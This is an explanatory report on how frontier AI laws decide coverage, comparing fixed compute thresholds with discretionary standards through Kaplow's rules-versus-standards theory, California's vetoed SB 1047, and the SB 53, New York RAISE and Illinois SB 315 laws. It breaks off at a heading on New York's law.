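# Fixed Triggers and Official Discretion in Frontier AI Law

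## What separates a fixed trigger from a discretionary standard?

Frontier AI laws deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Any such law needs a condition that determines when it applies. California, New York and Illinois use a fixed trigger, a legal condition that a measurable fact either meets or does not meet. In these states, a model counts as a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, finds the same threshold in a draft federal bill. The states could instead have used a discretionary standard, which an official or a court has to apply by judgment, such as whether a model "poses an unreasonable risk" to the public. Two auditors with the same training records should agree on whether a model exceeds the threshold, while two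 honest officials with the same safety file could easily disagree on whether its risk is unreasonable.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a primer from a Washington think tank, compares an operation to moving beads on an abacus and describes compute as the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. Compute is only an indirect indicator of danger, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may be able to do more harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as at best a proxy for a proxy.

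A coverage trigger determines which models or companies a law applies to, and therefore who has to publish a safety plan or report accidents. An intervention trigger determines when a government may restrict, correct or stop a particular model. Lawmakers can choose between a fixed number and an official's judgment separately for each trigger. For example, a law might cover models above a compute threshold but let an official judge when to stop one.

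The need to decide early whether a law covers a developer favors numerical triggers. In *From Principles to Rules*, a book chapter on how to regulate frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that developers need to know whether a law applies to them before the first duty falls due, which may be before training begins. A model's abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a duty that starts earlier cannot sensibly depend on them, but a developer can estimate compute in advance. Officials usually intervene later, when the model exists and they can test it or look at what it has done.

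### Content before the act, or after it

Louis Kaplow's influential economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by timing alone. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency supplies the content of a standard afterward, when it decides what the words meant for something that has already happened. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of a water pollution law, which could either list the hazardous substances that nobody may release or simply forbid the release of "hazardous substances". Someone has to find out which substances are hazardous in either case, but the list requires that work in advance, while the general ban leaves it until a release leads to a dispute. The 10^26 threshold corresponds to the list, and "unreasonable risk" corresponds to the general ban.

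Rules can be more detailed than standards. A tax code consists of rules, and it is far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if a court asked it what a fair tax payment would be. People often assume that standards are subtler because a judge can consider everything, but Kaplow thought this assumption relied on judges having unlimited time and money. In AI law, a fixed trigger can use different numbers for different kinds of model, and an official with little time may judge "unreasonable risk" on only two or three considerations.

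The wording of a law does not settle whether it is a rule or a standard. Kaplow treats a general ban on dangerous substances as essentially a rule if everyone knows that the court will follow a certain government study, since companies can look up the answer. An "unreasonable risk" clause would become more like a rule in the same way if an agency published its tests and kept to them. Precedent has a similar effect, but more slowly, as each decision turns part of the standard into a rule for the next case. Kaplow was sceptical of waiting for precedent, because companies lack guidance in the meantime and the court often ends up knowing little more than the lawmaker could have learned from a study at the start. With only a few frontier developers, there would be few cases, so precedent would probably build up slowly.

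### What each costs to write and to use

A rule costs more to write, because the research comes first. It costs less to use, both for the company that is deciding what to do and for the official who checks. How often people will use the law therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 for each use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 for each use. After *n* uses the totals are

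rule: 100 + *n*  standard: 10 + 10*n*

and they are equal when 90 = 9*n*, that is, at ten uses. Only from the eleventh use onward is the rule cheaper.

| Uses | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 60 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 120 | 210 |
| 50 | 150 | 510 |

Kaplow used waste disposal to show when lawmakers should specify permitted methods in advance. They should do so for dry cleaners, because there are many small ones and each would have to repeat the same research under a vague law. For a chemical that hardly anyone handles, the lawmakers' research may never be worth the effort.

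Frontier AI resembles the rare chemical if a law covers five developers and each asks only once whether and how it applies. The standard then wins, 60 to 105. But Kaplow warned that an activity can be frequent even where court decisions are few, because every company that consults the law and complies has used it. If the five developers each check four models a year, they use the law twenty times in the first year, and by then the rule is well ahead. Organizations that the law doesn't cover also use it when they check whether it applies to them. A university laboratory can see in a minute that it is nowhere near 10^26 operations, but it might want a lawyer to interpret "unreasonable risk".

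However, a numerical trigger for AI may not last. If the lawmaker has to repeat the full study every year for three years, the rule costs 300 + *n*, and the break-even point rises from 10 uses to about 32. If each of the two later revisions costs only 20, the break-even point rises to about 14. In a field that changes this fast, much of the case for a fixed trigger therefore depends on the cost of revising it.

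The sum also omits predictability and the size of the stakes, which matter more for AI than the cost of legal work. Kaplow's full theory does include predictability. When companies can learn the law cheaply, more of them obey it, and fewer give up a harmless project out of fear. The subtleties of a standard applied in court affect behavior only to the extent that people could foresee them. As for the stakes, suppose that one wrong answer does harm worth 1,000 on the same scale. A percentage point of accuracy is then worth 10 for each use, which is more than the 9 that the rule saves. Where a mistake could kill many people, the expense of lawyers and studies hardly matters compared with which form of law gets more cases right.

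Speed is missing too, and it matters most when a government wants to intervene. An official can check a number in a day if the records are at hand, while a contested judgment can take months. Kaplow's theory is also less helpful for interventions. He built it for laws that deter people by penalizing what they have done, and said that the analysis differs for licenses and injunctions, which control what someone may do next. Officials decide on a license or injunction before it takes effect, whether they apply a fixed trigger or a standard. The contrast between deciding before and after people act may therefore disappear, and precision in the individual case is worth more. An order to stop a model also controls what someone may do next, so Kaplow's cost argument is a fairly good guide to coverage triggers but a weak one to intervention triggers. Even for intervention triggers, a government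 still has to choose between deciding for a whole class of models at once and deciding one model at a time.

### Catching too much and missing too much

A fixed trigger produces two kinds of error. It is over-inclusive when it catches cases that pose no real danger and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. In comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier models, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo (2025) compare thresholds to speed limits. They concede that choosing 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but say governments draw such lines all the time because most things worth regulating vary by degree.

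In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect a fixed compute threshold to produce two kinds of error, possibly at the same time. The law may keep burdening a very large model after a year of use has shown that its risks are few or manageable. It may also miss a model that falls below the threshold but is dangerous because better training methods get more capability from each operation, or because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They therefore want lawmakers to treat the threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, not as a precise indicator of harm.

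That advice fits coverage much better than intervention, because errors have different consequences in each. An over-inclusive coverage trigger makes the developer of a harmless model do paperwork, while an over-inclusive intervention trigger takes a harmless and perhaps useful product away from its users. Under-inclusion is serious in both cases, but with a gap in coverage the government may also never receive the information that would have led it to act. Schuett and colleagues observe that a cautious regime will set a broader trigger than a permissive one. The same statute can be cautious about coverage and sparing about intervention.

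Discretionary standards can cover too much or too little in practice, even when their wording does not. Schuett and colleagues say that principles, their word for requirements in broad terms, are usually neither over- nor under-inclusive. This is true of the wording, since "unreasonable risk" covers every unreasonable risk and nothing else. But the person applying it can still wrongly include or exclude a case, and the same chapter lists bias and arbitrariness among the dangers of broad principles. Such errors are harder to see than a badly placed number because they occur one decision at a time.

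Another drawback of precision is that it shows people where the limit is. Kaplow noted that specifying tax law in more detail in advance can help evaders, so some uncertainty may be desirable. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company built diesel cars to pass the official test while polluting far more on the road.

### Forms in between

Most laws fall somewhere between a fixed number and pure judgment. In Kaplow's account, a partial list or a set of criteria makes a law more like a rule, though not fully one, because it gives some guidance in advance.

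The European Union's AI Act combines several such devices. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category unless the developer proves otherwise, which makes the presumption rebuttable. The Center for Data Innovation explains that a developer can rebut it by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The threshold settles ordinary cases with little effort, and in disputed cases the burden of proof falls on the company, which holds most of the evidence.

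Below the compute threshold of 10^25, the Act still lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, place a model in the category after considering seven criteria. These include the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Exceeding the threshold is therefore enough to bring a model in, at least provisionally, but it isn't necessary. Developers can see from the list what officials will consider, but not how much weight each criterion carries, so a model with modest benchmark scores and a hundred million users might or might not be included.

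A rule can also set a number that an agency may update. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a collection of essays on legal definitions, notes that Congress has historically let agencies interpret definitions where technology changes fast. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took this approach. It broadly described the models it covered as those that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for identifying these models and keep them current. Until the department did so, a compute threshold of 10^26 operations applied.

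Export controls on supercomputers show why someone needs the power to revise a fixed trigger. In the 1990s, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the US government defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The power to change the number would not have fixed an obsolete measure. Likewise, an agency that may adjust only the quantity of compute cannot respond if compute stops being the right thing to count.

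Updating is also slow. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take public comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years, and White House review can add months more. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Courts are another obstacle. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court would now be more likely to decide for itself which reading was better. The paper advises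 Congress to explicitly authorize an agency to define "frontier model".

Legislators also have reason to hesitate, because an agency with power over a definition may stretch it, say from extreme risks to everyday chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo would address this with a purpose clause and reviews at predictable intervals. The clause could, for example, limit any update to the most advanced models in at least one domain or to models that substantially increase a named risk. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest that a law could release a model from some duties if, after months of use, it has not materially contributed to the risk the law addresses. The legislature can decide how much judgment this exemption requires by choosing between a formula and a set of factors, and between the developer's own word and a regulator's approval. A law with a fixed trigger and a discretionary exemption covers some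 models unnecessarily at first, but allows them to be released once there is evidence about each one.

### Principles first, rules later

A lawmaker can also change the mix of principles and rules over time. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and moving toward specific rules. Their sample principle is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", and a corresponding rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a prescribed protocol. Because they see a spectrum between principles and rules, they want lawmakers to decide how specific each requirement should be, so some could be rules from the start.

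The main reason is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices, while regulators lack both expertise and access to information. A detailed rule written under these conditions could easily prescribe the wrong thing, and companies would have little reason to do more than it required. But the chapter also assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and a company that interprets its own duties may do so in its own favor. To keep each developer from deciding for itself what "safe and secure" means, the chapter also recommends that regulators and outside parties closely monitor compliance and that governments urgently build up their own expertise.

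The chapter's argument also depends heavily on regulators being better at assessing what a company has done than at writing detailed rules for it. This is plausible, since a reviewer can compare several companies' answers. But it is also the argument's weakest point, because an agency too weak to write a sound test may be too weak to tell a good safety case from a merely confident one. The chapter also assumes that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is easier to believe of very large companies than of small ones. It accepts that heavier use of rules might be preferable if its assumptions fail.

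The recommendation concerns what developers must do, and it applies only partly to triggers. For coverage, Schuett and colleagues describe compute as an initial filter, followed by a risk assessment that determines whether further duties apply. Their reasons for starting with judgment apply more to that assessment and to intervention, where an official has to deal with dangers that no one had described when the legislature wrote the law.

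Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. These requirements did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the industry found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward broader principles. Schuett and colleagues add that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The US military had developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators knew more about it than the companies did, whereas AI companies know more about their technology than regulators do.

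## What did California's vetoed SB 1047 fix in numbers, and what did it leave to judgment?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a frontier AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener, used numbers to determine which models it covered, but its standard of conduct relied mostly on judgments of "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". Lawmakers passed the bill in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no court ever applied it. California's next frontier AI law grew out of the debate over it.

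### Which models the bill covered

Under SB 1047, a model was "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips or a large discount could not avoid coverage by citing its lower costs. The estimate had to be reasonable, so deciding coverage still required a little judgment.

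The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer.

The original developer also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", which the backers' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes as copies or modified versions of a covered model. Read literally, the bill's definition was narrower, because it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards might therefore have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This gap might not have mattered much, because the original developer had to test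 in advance for the risks of such modifications.

The bill also set a threshold for data centers. Operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

SB 1047 required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the two compute figures by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, and set figures that targeted models posing a "significant risk" of such harm. The bill therefore made revising the fixed trigger a matter of judgment. If the agency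 adopted no regulation, the original figures would stay in force.

The agency had no power over the dollar figures, which changed only with inflation. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presented the $10 million floor as permanent protection for people who build on open-source models. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. But because a model had to pass both the compute and cost tests, the $100 million floor also limited how far the agency could widen coverage. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring in no new models, because any run below 10^26 would cost less than $100 million. If cloud prices then halved, a 10^26 run would cost $50 million and no longer be covered, and coverage would start at 2 × 10^26. Falling prices would have kept raising the effective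 compute threshold, and the agency could not have lowered it.

### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have reasonable protections against theft and misuse, a written safety and security protocol, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a covered model. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it or used it, even internally, for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

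The bill's definition of critical harm also set a threshold of $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them. The definition covered mass casualties from either cause or from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". It also included a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. The $500 million threshold measures the size of a harm but does not measure its probability, so a developer deciding whether to release a model would still have had to judge how likely such damage was and how much likelihood was tolerable.

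Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives developers little guidance. The bill listed four considerations for courts, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers could have raised the standard as safety practices improved, but it would have been little use if every company was careless. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance". Wiener weakened this in August because, as Calvin explained, models can behave in unexpected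 ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

The bill also required each developer to turn part of this standard into rules for itself. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check compliance, and from 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. In Kaplow's terms, the developer would have supplied in advance some of the content that a court would otherwise supply afterward. But following its own protocol would not automatically have protected a company from liability, since a court could still have found the protocol too weak.

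The shutdown requirement combined a fixed duty with judgment. Every covered developer had to be able to promptly stop training and shut down all copies of the model under its control. The developer's own protocol had to describe when it would use this ability, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. No compute figure, test score or incident automatically triggered a shutdown. The requirement did not cover copies of an openly released model running on other people's machines.

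### What the attorney general had to show

No official could stop a model alone. The attorney general had to go to court, and the proof required depended on the remedy sought. To fine a developer for breaking its safety duties, the state had to show a violation and either a serious consequence, such as death, bodily harm or property damage, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, that is $10 million and then $30 million.

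The attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, for a violation that had not yet caused harm. Tech Policy Press complained that the August amendments let the attorney general sue only after a model caused harm, but the final text does not support that reading. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024), the company that develops the Claude models, pointed out that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". The state could have sued before training if a developer had no protocol, or before release if the model seemed too dangerous.

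It is less clear how hard it would have been to get an injunction. Calvin described the standard as high, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. However, a precedent about a hazardous waste site would probably have helped the state. Imperial County had permitted the site to take waste from geothermal plants and pesticide users, but a county official found that about 66 percent of the waste came from other industries. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, Chief Justice Bird (1983) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that a government does not always have to prove actual harm to get a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial. If a law specifically authorizes injunctions and the government will probably prove a violation, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

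A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The court must then weigh the actual harm to each side along with the strength of the government's case. The waste company failed because it had lost only revenue and could still accept the waste its permit allowed. An AI developer ordered to withdraw its main product would have a better argument. According to the law firm Severson, a later decision extended the presumption to orders that require a defendant to act, although courts scrutinize such orders more closely when they change the status quo. The government would therefore have found it easier to get an order blocking a release than one recalling a model already in use.

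The precedent would have been most useful for violations that are easy to prove, such as a missing protocol. To enforce the release ban, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was probably unreasonable, and the state might not have had the evidence in time. It could have demanded the full safety protocol and any audit report, but the developer would have had up to 30 days after the model's release or first use to submit the compliance statement that gave the outcome of its risk assessment. Unless a whistleblower came forward or the developer reported an incident, the attorney general might not have known there was a reason to use the power to prevent a release.

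### The veto and the replies to it

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's numerical thresholds. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

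Senator Scott Wiener's office, in its press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, mocked these criticisms as saying that the bill went both too far and not far enough. Wiener said it was absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and warned that companies building extremely powerful technology would now face no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The warning was a fair complaint about the result of the veto, but it didn't answer the point about small models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz came closer to an answer in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He agreed with Newsom that the choice of threshold was the key question, but wanted the law to target future, more capable models because those were the ones that could enable catastrophic harm. Anthropic had defended the thresholds before the veto, saying they focused on models requiring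 substantial resources and largely exempted smaller companies.

Newsom was right that the bill's coverage had a gap. A company could have spent $40 million on a specialized biology model and had no duties under the bill, however alarming its test results. The agency could not have closed this gap, because the model would still have been below the $100 million floor. Only the whistleblower provisions extended to models below the threshold, by protecting employees of a covered developer who reported an unreasonable risk from any of its models. But the gap was a reason to add the missing models to the bill, and the veto left the largest models uncovered too.

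Newsom's objection is much weaker against the bill's rules of conduct. He contrasted thresholds based on size and cost with an evaluation of a system's actual risks, but the bill required such an evaluation for every covered model. A developer could release a model of any size if the risk of critical harm was not unreasonable. Newsom did have a point about the fixed burdens. The developer of a harmless large model would still have had to pay for audits, a protocol and annual statements. Unlike the EU's rebuttable presumption, the bill gave the developer no way to escape these burdens by proving the model harmless.

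Governor Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings was about which harms the law should address. Whether a system handles sensitive data or makes important decisions matters more for privacy and discrimination than for the harms in SB 1047, since someone could seek help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot. Dropping the numerical thresholds altogether would also have made even small developers evaluate their models to find out whether the law applied to them, which is hard to reconcile with his concern for innovation.

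Anthropic's main worry had been the discretion the bill allowed, and in a letter before the August amendments it asked for changes to the broad powers to enforce the bill before any harm occurred. The amendments narrowed those powers and dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked auditors having to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". It thought detailed rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had established best practices.

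### The expert report and the next bill

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill, but its section on thresholds sorts the possible measures into four groups.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know it | Main weakness |
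|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can build influential and risky models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Poor predictor of risk |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of hacking skill | After development | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not know, especially if the model is open |

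Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare startups could exempt small companies, while one that fears misuse could test models for the relevant abilities. It should then ask whether the measure is available early enough, whether people agree on how to take it, and whether outsiders can check it. They warn that few companies may comply if they can decide whether a law covers them, as an earlier AI law in New York allowed. SB 1047 also relied on developers' own cost estimates, although the state could have compared them with cluster operators' records.

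The report accepts training compute as a first filter at most, partly because compute doesn't indicate how people will use a model. The working group received more than 60 responses to a draft. Of the respondents who discussed compute, some considered thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all acknowledged significant flaws. The group criticized reliance on compute alone more strongly in the final version than in the draft.

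This supports Newsom's doubts about size as a measure of danger, but it also supports much of the design he vetoed. SB 1047 used compute and cost as a filter and then required a risk assessment. It departed from the report's advice mainly in how its filter could be updated. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to replace the measure as well as the threshold, whereas California's agency could have changed only the threshold. They point to the EU's AI Act, which supplements its list of criteria with a scientific panel that can alert regulators to risky models the numerical thresholds miss.

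Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. In an analysis for the California Legislature, his office traced the bill's background to the working group. SB 53 took up the report's main themes of public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A State Assembly committee noted that an early version set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

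The report had less influence on thresholds. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's annual revenue, which must exceed $500 million before the heaviest duties apply. Revenue is a measure of the company, and the report had warned that thresholds of this kind could miss small developers with powerful models. Combining revenue with compute does at least exclude large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

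## Who is covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws, and what must they do?

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same test for who is covered. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to follow SB 53, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July. All three laws impose basic duties on developers that meet the 10^26 threshold and heavier duties on those that also meet SB 53's revenue test.

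### Compute first, then revenue

The compute threshold applies only to a "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the laws, however much compute it took to train. The laws set no numerical test for how broad or general a model must be, so applying this part of the definition requires some judgment, though probably not for the chatbots and coding agents the legislatures had in mind.

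A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York the definition includes compute that the developer "intends to use", so a company's duties can begin at the start of a large training run, months before it reaches the threshold. Some well-known developers may fall below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models were below it as of October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

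A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through other companies. A laboratory with $80 million in annual revenue is therefore large if its affiliates have another $600 million, even if all of their revenue comes from advertising. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control. None of the three definitions explains what control means, which could matter for laboratories that depend heavily on one investor.

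New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 does not explicitly limit its coverage to developers based in California, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, while California has no such exemption.

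### How to count the operations

Developers can estimate the compute for a training run in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. The six is a rule of thumb. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is

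6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4 percent below the threshold. But all three laws add the compute that the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. If the developer fine-tunes the model with another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total is

9.6 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26 operations,

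and the result is a frontier model.

If the developer released the original model in March and the fine-tuned one in September, it would owe a transparency report only for the September release. But if it had planned the fine-tuning from the beginning, it would have intended to use more than 10^26 operations, so in California and New York it would have been a frontier developer since the first day of training. A developer that made an identical model but thought of the fine-tuning only in the summer would have become a frontier developer later.

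The laws do not prescribe a method of counting operations. An estimate that is 5 percent too high would put the March model at 1.008 × 10^26 operations and make it a frontier model without any fine-tuning. Two auditors with the same records might therefore disagree about a model this close to the threshold, but they would agree about one at 10^25 or 10^27.

If a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23 more, the result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training. But in California and New York the startup is not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose compute counts. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers in New York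 either, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Basic and heavier duties

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In all three laws, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of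 mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators, among other things. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models to the state, normally every three months.

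The laws leave most of a framework's content to the company. A large frontier developer must address each required subject, but it can choose its own capability thresholds and safeguards. If it then breaks its published framework, it violates the law. An ambitious framework therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. New York requires slightly more than California's SB 53. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

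John Bailey defends this kind of law in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy while relying on the companies' expertise. These are good reasons to let developers revise their own safety practices, but they do not justify the coverage trigger, which is itself a prescriptive rule about a changing technology. *Trust but Verify* also lists which companies to cover among the design questions that California faces.

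The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined, because the main penalty clause in all three laws applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and never publishes a transparency report has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under that clause.

The table compares the three laws. The Illinois column uses the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that one chamber sent to the other. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the signed law by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the same penalties and audit date.

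| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Every frontier developer | Transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developers | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the state's costs | Same as New York, but with a yearly statement |
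| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Rulemaking power | May accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General power to implement the law, including new reporting duties | No general power, but the agency may accept equivalent federal rules |
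| Who recommends new thresholds | Department of Technology, every year, starting by January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every year from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency, every year, starting by January 1, 2029 |
| Who can change them | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first violation.

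Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audits should expose a developer that ignores its own commitments. However, an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework, because the law requires the auditor to assess compliance, not whether the model is safe enough to release.

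### How New York's law changed

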